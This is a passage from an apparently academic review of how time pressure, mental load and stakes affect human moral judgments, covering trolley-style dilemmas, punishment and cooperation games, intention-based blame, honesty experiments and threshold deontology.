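The second and third rows look the same in standard dilemmas, because she rejects 57% of the killings in both. The first and last rows also look the same. Load could weaken the influence of both the rule and the outcomes, and a researcher using only standard dilemmas would report no effect.

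In Conway and Gawronski's experiment with 56 students, memorising a string of characters lowered U but not D. Later results have been mixed. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) describes an experiment in which time pressure lowered D among religious people and had no effect on U. In the smaller meta-analysis, the pooled effect on U across 12 experiments was 0.11 standard deviations in the predicted direction, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.23.

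Quinlan and Cohen object that process dissociation takes for granted much of what it is supposed to test. It assumes that people use only these two kinds of moral reasoning, that each kind always leads to the same answer to a given dilemma, and that people apply it without error. The last assumption matters most when people are distracted. Someone who answered every dilemma by tossing a coin would reject half the killings of each kind, so she would score 0 for U and 0.50 for D, which would count as a moderate commitment to the rule against harm.

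Carelessness could also produce an effect like the one Conway and Gawronski found. Suppose load makes the woman in the table answer one dilemma in five at random, but she reasons exactly as before on the rest. She would then reject harm in 74% of congruent dilemmas and, as before, in 50% of incongruent ones. Her U would fall from 0.30 to 0.24 and her D from 0.71 to 0.66. A small fall in U is therefore poor evidence that distracted people care less about outcomes, especially since Isler and Yilmaz found that time pressure makes answers noisier.

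Quinlan and Cohen argue that the dual-process model cannot be falsified, because it doesn't specify when the emotional response will occur or how the two processes compete. This seems too strong, since they also argue that the evidence contradicts the model, which would be impossible if it made no predictions. The model does predict that load reduces consequentialist judgments, though only vaguely by how much, and the evidence could have supported that prediction much more strongly than it has.

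Gawronski and colleagues later addressed another problem with these dilemmas. Refusing to kill also means doing nothing, so a refusal could reflect either a moral rule or a preference for inaction. Their CNI model adds dilemmas in which a moral rule requires action, so people who follow the rule will act and people who prefer inaction will not. It estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

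In two experiments with 194 people each, mental load strengthened the preference for inaction but did not change sensitivity to consequences or to moral norms. When Meike Kroneisen and Sarah Steghaus used time pressure instead, sensitivity to consequences fell and the other two measures did not change. In a follow-up, they told people either to deliberate or to answer intuitively, but this did not significantly affect sensitivity to consequences.

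### What people notice under load

Someone who refuses to kill while distracted may not have thought about the people she could have saved, or she may have thought about them and refused anyway. In the simplest version of Greene's model, the fast response determines her answer before she has weighed the lives. Białek and De Neys (2017) tested this in *Dual processes and moral conflict* with two versions of each dilemma. In one, the act would kill a few people to save more, so the rule against killing conflicted with saving the most lives. In the other, the act would kill more people to save fewer, so refusing both followed the rule and saved more lives.

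Participants read the background to a dilemma and then had to remember a pattern of dots on a 4 × 4 grid. Half saw a simple line of four dots, and the rest saw five scattered dots. They learned what the choice was only after seeing the pattern, so they couldn't decide before the memory load began. After answering, they rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

People who refused to kill were about 0.66 points less confident when killing would have saved more lives than when it would have saved fewer. The mental load from the scattered dots did not significantly change this gap. A second experiment had much the same result, and in a third, people said that the conflicting dilemmas were harder and left them more torn, again regardless of load. Across all three experiments, the pooled data were at least 32 times more likely if load has no effect on sensitivity to the conflict than if it has one.

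Białek and De Neys conclude that people grasp the case for saving more lives intuitively. But memorising the dot patterns may have left people some room for slower thinking. The researchers excluded those who remembered the patterns badly, and the rest recognised about 94% of the scattered ones, so the task can't have overwhelmed them. If the task was too easy to prevent slow thinking, though, the many experiments that used it to test Greene's model are also uninformative.

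Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people to answer a dilemma immediately, then think it over and answer again. Quinlan and Cohen report that about 74% of the pairs of answers were consequentialist both times, and only 11% changed from deontological to consequentialist. So nearly nine in ten of the final consequentialist answers had already been consequentialist before people took time to think.

The wording of the question may explain some of the conflicting results. In their first experiment, Białek and De Neys asked "Would you do it?", and mental load made people less willing to kill a few to save more. In the other two, they asked whether the act was morally acceptable, and load had no significant effect. People were more likely to say they would act (80%) than to call the act acceptable (66% and 71%). Load may affect what people think they would do more than what they think is right.

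### Encouraging people to think

If deontological judgments come from a failure to reflect, people who reflect more should make fewer of them. In 2012 Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Greene gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, such as the bat-and-ball problem, either before or after moral dilemmas. Those who did the puzzles first gave more consequentialist answers, apparently because the puzzles had made them distrust their first thoughts.

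FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two attempts to reproduce this finding, both of which failed. Florian Cova and a large group of colleagues published one in 2018, using 298 participants. Veronica Boyce and her colleagues published the other in 2023, from a long-running series of student replication projects. The original finding was probably either a fluke or much weaker than it seemed. It may also be that a few puzzles don't make people more reflective, since Isler and Yilmaz found it so hard to encourage thought by other means.

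Ng and colleagues tried something more specific. They told some participants to think of reasons that would justify their answers and warned them that they would have to explain some of them at the end. They told others to trust their gut reactions. Everyone judged 48 dilemmas, made up of 12 situations in four versions each. Thinking about reasons raised sensitivity to moral norms in all three of their experiments, on a scale from 0 to 1:

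| Participants | Gut reactions | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 165 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 249 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 503 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Sensitivity to consequences rose slightly in the second experiment and did not change significantly in the other two. The groups took about the same time to answer, once the researchers had excluded a few very slow people from the first experiment. The third experiment also included a group who had to stop and think about their gut reactions. Their sensitivity to norms was 0.59, no higher than that of people who simply followed their gut reactions. So the effect seems to come from what people thought about rather than how long they thought.

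This fits poorly with the idea that people follow rules when they think fast. But only the group who thought about reasons expected to explain themselves, and people who have to defend an answer may choose one that is easy to defend, such as refusing because "it would have been killing". Everett, Pizarro and Crockett found that people who refuse to sacrifice someone seem more trustworthy, so participants may also have wanted to make a good impression. An experiment could separate the effect of thinking about reasons from the effect of expecting to explain them by asking people to think of reasons that nobody else will see.

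In standard dilemmas, where breaking a rule would save more people, the two groups did not differ significantly in any of the three experiments. In the first, both accepted breaking the rule in about five of twelve cases. The difference appeared only when Ng and colleagues looked at all four kinds of dilemma together, including those in which a rule required someone to act.

### Do people use fewer cues, or different ones?

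Even if mental load reliably pushed people from "save the most lives" to "do not kill", their judgments wouldn't necessarily become simpler. Both rules are short, and each depends on a single cue, either the number of lives or whether the act would kill someone. If deliberation pushed people back towards saving the most lives, it would likewise replace one simple rule with another, without making their judgments richer.

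Policy complexity, the measure that Lai and Gershman use, gives a more exact answer, but it depends on which dilemmas the researcher chooses. If every case is a standard dilemma, someone who follows either rule gives the same answer each time, so both policies take 0 bits. If half of the cases are congruent, "save the most lives" takes 1 bit, because it accepts half of the acts and rejects the rest, while "do not kill" still takes 0. But if a moral rule requires action in half of the cases and forbids it in the rest, following moral rules also takes 1 bit. The same shift in judgment could therefore look like a simplification in one study and not in another.

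A better question is whether pressure makes cues lose their influence. If it simplifies judgment, people in a hurry should treat different cases more alike. We can check this roughly with figures from Tinghög and colleagues. With a time limit, the share of people who accepted the killing was 41 percentage points higher in Switch than in Footbridge, compared with 44 points among those who had to wait. Under mental load the gap was 58 points, compared with 61 without it. People with less time or attention distinguished between the two cases almost as much as the others did.

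Studies have also tested whether pressure changes how much the number of lives matters. In each of their experiments, Białek and De Neys varied how many people the killing would save. Under load, this number affected people's answers less in the first experiment, more in the second, and about the same amount in the third. Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon compared killing one person to save five with killing one to save 500. According to Quinlan and Cohen, critics have pointed out that the larger number made people more willing to kill only when they were under load or short of time. If so, pressure led people to use a cue, the number of lives saved, that did not otherwise affect their judgments.

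*Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (Zheng, Wang and Tian, 2025) provides the best evidence of a cue losing its effect. University students in China considered dilemmas in which five people could be saved if the student killed one person, or if the student let a friend do it. When students had an easy pattern of dots to remember, they chose to save the five 57% of the time if they had to kill and 75% of the time if they only had to let the friend do it. With a hard pattern, the figures were 71% and 70%. The students no longer distinguished between doing harm and allowing it, and they were more willing to kill, which is the opposite of what Greene's model predicts.

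A simpler explanation may be that distracted people say "yes" more often. To save the five, students had to answer "yes" to pulling the lever themselves but "no" to stopping their friend. A tendency to say "yes" would therefore raise consequentialist answers in the first case and lower them slightly in the second, which matches the results.

In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues made the victim a relative. Load raised the share who would sacrifice him from 34% to 50%, whether they had to act or stand back, so a habit of saying "yes" cannot explain that result. But this time the students distinguished between acting and standing back about as much under load as without it. If limited attention removes this cue, it doesn't do so consistently. (The effects of pressure may be different again in ordinary life, where according to Zhang and Huang (2026), in *The influence of self-relevance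 under time pressure on moral decision-making*, people with only two or three seconds to decide were more willing to help.)

Even if mental load consistently led people to use fewer cues, this would be better evidence of how they decide than of what they value. Zheng and colleagues randomly assigned students to remember easy or hard dot patterns, so the two groups presumably cared about much the same things at the start, and a few minutes of remembering dots is unlikely to have changed that.

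A review of 53 articles on sacrificial dilemmas lists 36 features of the situation that affect people's judgments without changing what a utilitarian or a deontologist would recommend. Experimenters have so far varied only one or two features under load. They could test more directly whether people simplify under load by varying several of these features at once, with and without load, and counting how many still affected judgments.

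## Time pressure and mental load in cooperation, honesty, blame and punishment

If people simplify moral judgments because their minds are limited, they should consider fewer cues and treat different cases more alike when they are hurried or distracted. Studies of sacrificial dilemmas gave this prediction little support, but these dilemmas test it poorly because they contain few cues to ignore. Everyday conduct depends on more cues, such as whether the other person cheated first, whether someone meant to do harm, and who loses out from a lie.

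### How people choose when time is short

Some of the best evidence that pressure simplifies decisions comes from non-moral choices. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) first used a computer simulation to work out how someone in a hurry ought to choose. Suppose a woman choosing a flat cares about rent, size and noise. The thorough method is to score every flat on every feature, multiply each score by the feature's importance, and add the results. A low rent can then make up for a noisy street. A shortcut called elimination by aspects avoids such trade-offs. She starts with the most important feature, rejects every flat that fails to meet a cut-off for it, and repeats with the next feature until one flat remains.

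Payne and colleagues measured effort by counting small mental steps, such as reading a value or comparing two values. They scored the thorough method with no limit on steps as 1 and a random choice as 0. When they allowed only 50 steps, the thorough method's score fell to 0.2 in one type of problem, because 50 steps were too few to look at all the options. The average score for elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56.

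Payne and colleagues then tested 16 students, who chose between four gambles. Each payoff and probability was hidden in a box that opened when the student moved the mouse over it. With a 15-second limit, students opened about 17 boxes per problem instead of 35, and looked at each for 0.49 seconds instead of 0.67. They spent 40% of their looking time on the most likely outcome, up from 37%. They also moved slightly towards comparing the gambles one feature at a time, as in elimination by aspects, but this shift just missed statistical significance. Ten other students, who had 25 seconds, sped up and perhaps focused a little more on the most likely outcome, but did not change their method. The researchers suggest that people first speed up, then filter out less important information, and change their method only under severe pressure.

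Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, found that people used much the same mix of methods whether they were told to decide quickly and intuitively or to deliberate. The study asked 128 people to choose between pairs of stocks, using forecasts from four experts with different track records. The intuitive group took 5.6 seconds on average and chose the better stock 87% of the time, compared with 9.2 seconds and 91% for the deliberating group. Simple rules best described only 13% of the participants.

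These people had no deadline and had all the forecasts in front of them, whereas the students with the gambles had to look for information. Time pressure may therefore limit what people find out more than how they combine what they already know. For example, someone in a hurry who hears that a colleague lied may not ask why, but if she already knows that he was protecting a friend, she may well take it into account.

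### Punishing the wrong people

Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024), in *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, studied when people punish a partner, a choice that ought to depend on one obvious cue, whether the partner cooperated. Their 206 participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gains 10 cents. If only one defects, the defector gains 20 cents and the other player loses 10. If both defect, nobody gains or loses. After each round, participants could pay between 1 and 5 cents to take ten times as much from their partner. They met 20 partners once each, and half of the partners defected. The partners were computer programs shown with photographs of faces.

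Half of the participants had five seconds for each decision, and the rest had no time limit. Time pressure reduced what the researchers call moral punishment, in which a cooperator punishes a defector, and increased antisocial punishment, in which a defector punishes a cooperator. It also made people more likely to punish regardless of what had happened in the round. This was the largest of the three effects, though all were small. The partner's move stayed on the screen, so the effects weren't due to people forgetting it.

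Mental load had similar effects in an earlier experiment, also with 206 people. In *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021), half of them classified piano tones while they played. This half showed less moral punishment and more indiscriminate punishment than the other half, with no significant difference in antisocial punishment.

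In both experiments, then, people under pressure drew a coarser distinction between partners who deserved punishment and partners who didn't. But, as in Conway and Gawronski's experiment on dilemmas, careless answers could produce much the same result. The researchers estimate moral punishment (M) from this equation, where b is the chance that a cooperating player punishes someone who also cooperated:

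chance of punishing a defector = M + (1 − M) × b

Suppose a woman always cooperates, and punishes 50% of defectors and 5% of cooperators, so b is 0.05 and M is 0.47. If time pressure makes her toss a coin to decide whether to punish in one round out of five, she still punishes 50% of defectors but now punishes 14% of cooperators, so M falls to 0.42.

Carelessness probably doesn't explain everything. Random answers should lower the estimate of antisocial punishment too, but under time pressure it rose. (It could still rise if the most careless people were also the likeliest to defect.)

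A third experiment is easier to check because it reports how often people punished. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Cognitive Load on Cooperation and Antisocial Punishment*, had students in China play ten rounds of a similar game while remembering a number. Students remembering three digits punished 76% of free riders (partners who had contributed less than they had), and students remembering eight digits punished 73%, not a significant difference. But the eight-digit group punished in an average of 2.6 rounds when their partner had contributed at least as much as they had, compared with 1.0 for the three-digit group. Based on these figures, the chance of punishing such a partner was about 12% with three digits and about 35% with eight.

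The students who had to remember eight digits punished almost twice as often as the others. According to Lai and Gershman's theory, having less capacity should instead have made them fall back on their most common choice, which in this game was to punish nobody. Punishing nobody would also have cost them nothing.

Random choice fits the results much better. Students could spend 0, 1, 2 or 3 tokens on punishment, so someone who picked at random would punish three times out of four. If the students with eight digits to remember picked at random in 37% of rounds and otherwise behaved like the rest, they would have punished 76% of free riders and 35% of the other partners, which is very close to what happened. That is a high rate of random choice for such a small memory task, and irritation may explain some of the extra punishment. But there is little sign that the students had adopted a simpler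 rule.

Older studies of punishment under pressure mostly used the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, both get nothing. Researchers often treat rejecting a low offer as punishment, because the person rejecting it gives up money. According to Philippsen and colleagues, limiting people's thinking increased rejections in some studies, reduced them in others and made no difference in several. In one study without a clear effect, Olschewski and colleagues concluded that mental load made people's choices less consistent rather than changing their preferences.

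Philippsen and colleagues also tested the effect of extra time in an experiment with 508 participants. Half had to wait 30 seconds and think before they could punish. They did more moral punishment than those who decided at once, but also more often punished defectors after defecting themselves. Indiscriminate punishment did not fall, so the effects of extra time were not simply the opposite of the effects of time pressure.

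In a final experiment with 527 participants, everyone had to wait. The researchers told half to think about how fair their partner had been, and the other half to think about how a punishment would affect their own balance. Those who thought about their balance did less moral punishment and more antisocial and indiscriminate punishment. What people thought about mattered, as in Ng and colleagues' work on dilemmas. When more time changes someone's behaviour, the change may depend on which of her concerns she happens to think about.

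### Accidents and intentions

Nearly everyone distinguishes between harming someone on purpose and harming them by accident. In *A non-mentalistic cause-based heuristic in human social evaluations*, Marine Buon and her colleagues tested whether making this distinction takes mental effort. They showed adults cartoons in which a character hurt somebody by accident. People normally judge such a character leniently, because they give more weight to her harmless intention than to the harm she caused. When the participants had to do a difficult second task at the same time, they judged her harshly.

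The second task did not impair people's ability to detect intentions any more than their ability to detect who had caused the harm. This counts against the simplest explanation, that distracted people failed to notice the harm was an accident. Distraction also doesn't seem to make people more likely to see acts as intentional. One theory predicts that it would, because people automatically assume that an act was intended and need mental effort to see it as accidental. Eisenkoeck, de Fockert and Moore (2024), in *Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias*, tested this in two experiments and found that a memory load had no effect on how often people judged ambiguous acts to be intentional.

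Young children judge mainly by results, and pay more attention to intentions as they grow up. Justin Martin, Buon and Fiery Cushman found in *The Effect of Cognitive Load on Intent-Based Moral Judgment* (2021) that adults under mental load shift back toward judging by results, and that this shift has all the characteristic features of the childhood one. *The Dual Process model* (Zucchelli, Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti and colleagues, 2025) summarises three of the findings: load led adults to judge accidental harm to be more wrong, but did not change how they judged attempted harm, where someone means to hurt a person but fails, or how much punishment they thought anyone deserved.

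Mental load made people judge accidents more harshly but didn't change their judgments of failed attempts. If load had made people ignore intentions, they should also have become more lenient about failed attempts, since nobody got hurt. If it had made them answer at random, the harsh judgments of failed attempts and the mild judgments of accidents should both have moved towards the middle of the scale. It seems that distracted people condemn an act if they see either a bad intention or a bad result, and that they need some mental effort to let a good intention excuse a bad result.

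This is the clearest case of a moral judgment becoming coarser under load, but it would be odd to say that people's values had become simpler. They still condemned a failed attempt to hurt someone, which makes sense only if intentions mattered to them. A person who blames a waiter for spilling soup on her while she is trying to follow a phone call may well apologise once the call is over.

Mental load does not blur every distinction of this kind. People tend to call a bad side effect intentional if the person responsible foresaw it, even if she wasn't aiming at it, but they don't say this about a good side effect. This is called the Knobe effect, after the philosopher Joshua Knobe. In two experiments by Zucchelli and colleagues, load made people less willing to call good side effects intentional. If anything, that would sharpen the contrast between good and bad side effects, although the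 person's state of mind is the same in both cases.

### Cooperation as a habit

The psychologist David Rand has proposed that fast thinking makes people kinder. According to his social heuristics hypothesis, people learn habits that usually work and then apply them without much thought. Most of us deal mainly with people we will meet again, so cooperating is usually in our interest. In a single game with a stranger it isn't, but someone in a hurry may cooperate anyway out of habit. If she stops to think, she will notice that the stranger can't reward her or retaliate, and she may keep her money.

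On this theory, people under pressure lose track of whether their behaviour will have consequences for them later, so they treat single and repeated encounters alike. Deliberation lets them tell the two apart. The theory therefore predicts that deliberation will reduce pure cooperation, which doesn't benefit the cooperator, but not strategic cooperation, which does.

*Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016), a meta-analysis of 67 studies with 17,647 participants, found that pure cooperation was 17.3% higher when experimenters encouraged intuition than when they encouraged deliberation. Strategic cooperation did not differ significantly between the two.

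Later evidence has been much less favourable. In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated an experiment in which Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak had found that people gave more to a common fund when they had to decide within ten seconds. Across all participants, the time limit lowered contributions by less than half a percentage point. When the researchers counted only those who had kept to the time rules, as the original study did, people with a time limit gave about 10 points more. But roughly two-thirds of the people with a time limit had missed it. Those who met it may have been more cooperative to begin with, so leaving out the others makes the comparison unfair.

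In 2020 Amanda Kvarven and her colleagues published a larger meta-analysis of 82 experiments with 29,315 participants. They found a small overall effect in Rand's direction, but no detectable effect when they left out six experiments that had told people to rely on emotion instead of reason. Such an instruction may make people generous for reasons unrelated to a shortage of time or attention, either because it brings warm feelings to mind or because it hints at what the experimenter hopes to see.

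Pressure did not make people kinder in the punishment experiments either. The five-second limit in Philippsen and colleagues' first experiment had no significant effect on cooperation. In Zhao and colleagues' game, contributions collapsed faster among students who had to remember eight digits. Tinghög and colleagues also asked people to divide money between themselves and charities, and neither time pressure nor mental load had a significant overall effect on how much they gave.

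In Mieth and colleagues' experiment, people cooperated less when they had to classify tones at the same time. This doesn't count against the social heuristics hypothesis, because participants in that game did better by cooperating than by defecting. Any partner who had cooperated would punish a participant for defecting, by between 10 and 90 cents. If the average punishment was 50 cents, a participant who defected against a cooperator would gain 20 cents and then lose 50, a net loss of 30. Defecting against another defector brought nothing. Half of the partners were of each type, so a participant who always defected would lose an average of 15 cents a round. One who always cooperated would gain 10 cents with a cooperator and lose 10 with a defector, and so break even on average.

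Participants without the second task cooperated more in the second half of the experiment than in the first, as if they had worked this out, and their indiscriminate punishing fell significantly. Neither change was significant among participants who were also classifying tones. Mieth and colleagues do not report a direct test of whether the two groups improved by different amounts, so this is only a hint that load slows learning as well as individual decisions. If it does, people who are always distracted might keep for years a crude habit that others would soon refine.

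### Lies with and without a victim

Experiments on honesty usually let people earn more by lying. For example, participants might roll a die in private and receive more money for reporting a higher number. Nils Köbis and his colleagues pooled this research in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (2019) and separated lies that cost a particular person money from lies with an abstract victim, such as the experimenter's budget.

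When the victim was abstract, encouraging intuition led more people to lie. The odds ratio was about 1.46, so if half of the people who deliberated lied, about 59% of those who relied on intuition would. Their lies were also bigger, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. When the victim was a particular person, encouraging intuition had no significant effect.

These results suggest that people under pressure distinguish more between the two kinds of victim, because intuition increased only the lies that hurt nobody in particular. If pressure made people ignore cues, they would distinguish less. Köbis and his colleagues think that two fast responses may be at work, a temptation to take the money and a reluctance to hurt someone, and that these cancel out when there is a concrete victim. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because far fewer studies had a concrete victim than an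 abstract one, and results varied widely between studies.

So intuition seems to encourage selfishness in some situations but not in others. In *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, Capraro (2019, published in a journal in 2024) looked for a pattern across research on cooperation, altruism, honesty, the return of favours and injuries, and deontological judgments. Capraro concludes that intuition favours heuristics connected with self-preservation. These heuristics lead people to avoid being harmed, to avoid harming others, especially when doing so might put them at risk too, and to dislike having less than someone else.

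This accounts quite well for the findings on lying, since a lie without a particular victim benefits the liar and gives nobody an obvious reason to retaliate. It fits the punishment experiments less well. When someone cooperated and her partner defected, she ended up 30 cents behind. She could then pay 3 cents to take 30 from the defector, which would almost close the gap. A person who disliked having less should have wanted to do this, but people with a five-second limit did it less often than people without one. Perhaps they cared more about keeping their 3 cents. In that case, two of the self-protective heuristics conflict, and we can't predict what a hurried person will do until we know which one is stronger.

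Even if Capraro is right, the fast responses don't amount to a single simple value. A player who cared only about her own earnings would never pay to punish a stranger she wouldn't meet again, and would lie whenever she could profit from it without being caught. People in these experiments still responded to harm to themselves, harm to others and their partner's earnings when they had only seconds to decide or had to classify tones at the same time.

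## Whether rules replace richer values or only stand in for them

Deadlines and memory tasks make thinking harder. Researchers can also raise the stakes to make thinking more worthwhile, and see whether people again consider the concerns that a simple rule leaves out.

### Raising the stakes

Wu and colleagues tried this with 200 people, 50 in each of four groups. Two groups read about the doctor with ten patients in line, the first of whom was never the sickest. The other two read about Hank, whom a mysterious stranger offers money for painting ten neighbours' front doors blue. The stranger offers $50,000 in the low-stakes version and $5 million in the high-stakes one. Participants rated how acceptable it would be to follow the usual rule and how acceptable it would be to break it, from 1 to 7. (The researchers also put the questions to three language models, with mixed results.)

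| Judgment | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the first patient in line | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Treat someone else first | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Turn the stranger away | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Accept the stranger's offer | 4.4 | 5.3 |

In the clinic case, higher stakes reversed people's preference. The two shifts were about 1 and 0.75 standard deviations, compared with about 0.3 and 0.6 in the property case. There, people still thought it more acceptable to turn the stranger away, even with $5 million on offer. The evidence for the fall from 6.4 to 5.9 is also weak. The fall was statistically significant in a one-sided test, which looks only for a change in the predicted direction, but would not have been in the usual two-sided test.

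Participants also said in their own words what ought to happen. At high stakes, more of them wanted the doctor to start with a sicker patient. They were asked how much Hank should pay his neighbours if he accepted. In the high-stakes version, a distinct group chose half the money, or $250,000 per neighbour. The low-stakes version had no such group, and more people chose small sums that would roughly cover the damage.

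Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that people follow a rule when little depends on it and think more carefully when a lot does. But the gap in severity between the first patient and the sickest was the same in both versions of the clinic story. On Agrawal and Danks's model, extra thought was therefore worth no more at high stakes, unless the step from medium to severe illness matters more than the step from mild to medium. It probably does, since severe illness can kill, but then people may simply have been responding to the danger.

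The rating of 4.2 for breaking the queue at low stakes is also much higher than we would expect if everyone in that group had considered only who arrived first. It is close to the middle of the scale, which meant "neutral/unsure". Either many people in the group already gave some weight to need, or some used the rule and others didn't.

### People who switch and people who don't

Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource‐Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, looked for such a mixture. They used a case that people could judge either by a standard rule or by imagining what the two people involved would agree to, and fitted a model to each participant's answers. About a third followed the rule when stakes were low and switched to imagined bargaining when they were high. Another third followed the rule throughout, and the rest used imagined bargaining throughout. A model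 in which people think harder when less is at stake failed to fit the data, but it was a weak alternative.

So a change in a group's average may come from a minority. For the people who switched, the rule seems to have stood in for something else. Those who always bargained showed a richer concern even when little was at stake. Those who always followed the rule may value it for itself, or may have needed higher stakes to reconsider.

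Experiments with a wider range of stakes suggest that strict rule-followers are common. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) told 360 people that the stranger offered Hank money to damage a neighbour's property. The offer varied between groups, from $100 to $1 million. Each person judged ten kinds of damage, from painting the mailbox blue to demolishing the house. Approval rose with the offer and fell with the compensation that other people said they would want. But about 60% of participants rejected all ten kinds of damage, and approval rarely exceeded half for any sum of money. Approval was higher in a version where the stranger threatened the life of Hank's son.

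A second experiment gives a better idea of what the property rule might stand in for. In it, Hank can earn $1 million by picking a name from the phone book and painting that person's house. He picks Steve, a stranger he cannot contact in time. Hank has also read about Carol, whose house somebody painted by mistake. Of 163 participants, 42% said Hank should take the money and pay Steve, 42% said he should refuse, and about 10% said he should pay both Steve and Carol. Only 2% wanted him to give it all to charity, where it would probably do the most good.

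Most people who set the rule aside therefore seem to have cared much more about how the deal affected the owner than about the greatest total benefit. Those who refused may have cared about Steve just as much, but believed that only his actual permission would make it acceptable. If so, they were not using the rule as a shortcut, and might still have told Hank to send the stranger away after thinking about the case for longer.

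People also recognise exceptions to rules about queues. Wu and colleagues cite earlier experiments on cutting in line, in which people considered the consequences and what would happen if everyone did the same. Someone who goes to the front of a café queue to pick up a spoon delays nobody, and the queue would still work if everyone did it. Ordering lunch for six there would delay everyone, and if others did the same there would soon be no queue. A person who can tell these cases apart has some idea of what the rule is for, even if she normally just waits her turn.

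### Rules that give way at a threshold

Raising the stakes has a serious weakness as a test of whether people use rules to save effort. Some people accept threshold deontology, the view that we should follow moral rules until the consequences of doing so become bad enough, and then do whatever has the best outcome. The legal philosopher Michael Moore defended this view in 1997. Larry Alexander and other critics doubt that anyone can justify any such threshold, but people might judge this way even if they couldn't justify their threshold.

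A threshold deontologist and someone who thinks only when it seems worth the effort would answer Wu and colleagues' questions in much the same way. The threshold deontologist thinks that taking turns matters in itself and that health matters too, so she favors taking turns when symptoms are mild and health when someone is severely ill. She holds both values throughout and may think equally hard in both cases. Wu and colleagues varied how ill the patients were but not how much time, attention or memory participants had, so their results cannot distinguish the two. The people who switched in Trujillo and colleagues' experiment could also have been threshold deontologists.

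Some evidence suggests that people care about taking turns for its own sake. *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism* (Mullen and Bauman, 2026) describes research in which people often accept outcomes they would otherwise reject if they think the procedure was fair. A patient who waits behind someone less ill may accept the delay because everyone waited in the same line.

Higher stakes also complicate experiments with real money because they make it more expensive to behave well. Agrawal and Danks think that people give away a smaller share of larger sums because they are readier to reconsider a norm of fairness when more money is involved. But *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap*, a set of experiments from 2016, found that some people cooperate when it costs them little and stop when it costs them more. These "bargain hunters" may want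 to do the right thing but be willing to pay only a little for it, in which case they need not think any harder when the stakes are high.

Wu and colleagues avoided this problem because their participants had nothing to gain or lose from what the doctor or Hank did. But while the doctor has more reason to think carefully when her patients are severely ill, the participants earned $15 an hour whatever they answered. The results therefore count as evidence of resource rationality only if we assume that people put as much effort into judging a story as would make sense for the characters in it.

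High stakes don't always weaken rules, either. Five lives depend on the choice in Footbridge, yet most people still reject pushing the man. Perhaps they think carefully and decide that the rule against killing should take priority. That is compatible with resource rationality, but it means we can't conclude that someone who follows a rule has failed to think.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

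Wu and colleagues suggest giving people less time, or encouraging them to think for longer, as a further test. Researchers could vary the stakes at the same time. Suppose treating the sickest patient first would do 2, 5 or 8 units of good. Working this out takes a participant 3 units of effort, or 6 if she is also memorising a pattern of dots. If she uses the queue as a shortcut, and can tell roughly how much is at stake, she will work it out only when the likely benefit exceeds the effort. A threshold deontologist might instead break the queue whenever the benefit exceeds 4.

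| Benefit of breaking the queue | Shortcut, no memory task | Shortcut, memory task | Threshold, with or without memory task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 5 | Break | Keep | Break |
| 8 | Break | Break | Break |

The two people answer differently only at the middle level, so researchers who used just a low and a high level could easily miss the difference. They would also have to make sure the memory task didn't stop the threshold deontologist from noticing how ill the patients were. They could leave the symptoms on the screen while people answered and check afterwards that everyone had understood them.

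It would help to hide each patient's symptoms in a box that participants had to open, as Payne and colleagues did with gambles. Someone who never opens the boxes when the stakes are low is probably saving effort. Someone who opens them all, sees that the fourth patient is somewhat sicker than the first, and still keeps to the queue has evidently weighed need against something else they care about.

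Researchers could then ask the people who had the memory task to answer again without it. A person who had used a shortcut should change her answer at the middle level and regard the first one as a mistake, while a threshold deontologist should stand by hers.

### Keeping a verdict without a reason

The best-known evidence that people may value a rule for itself is moral dumbfounding, in which someone keeps a moral verdict but cannot give reasons that support it. In Haidt's story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on vacation from college, decide to have sex, using both the pill and a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it as a secret that makes them feel closer. Haidt and his colleagues found that people condemned this but struggled to say why.

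If the rule against incest only stood in for a concern about harm, people should not have applied it to a story in which nobody was harmed. An interviewer also challenged their reasons, which gave them cause to think further. Those who still objected therefore seem to have valued the rule for itself.

But this conclusion assumes that participants believed the story. Edward Royzman and two colleagues reported in 2015 that they did not accept its assurances that no harm would follow. A woman who thinks that Julie and Mark are likely to regret what they did is still judging by harm. Even if everything turned out well, that doesn't make it a sensible thing for a brother and sister to try. However, someone who finds incest repulsive may doubt the story because she wants to justify her verdict. To find out whether the doubt or the verdict comes first, researchers would have to vary how believable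 the story is and see whether verdicts change.

Agrawal and Danks's explanation, that reconsidering such a reliable rule isn't worth the effort, works even if people believe every word of Julie and Mark's story. They predict that people would reconsider the rule if the stakes were much higher, for instance if incest were the only way to save the world, and that people who met more cases like Julie and Mark's would learn finer rules. Agrawal and Danks suspect that something similar has already happened with trolley problems, as more people learned about them between 2000 and 2020.

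The first prediction is too easy to satisfy, because a threshold deontologist would make an exception to save the world too. It also fits poorly with the explanation it comes from. A participant gains nothing by saving an imaginary world or by judging Julie and Mark correctly, so she should have no more reason to think about one than the other.

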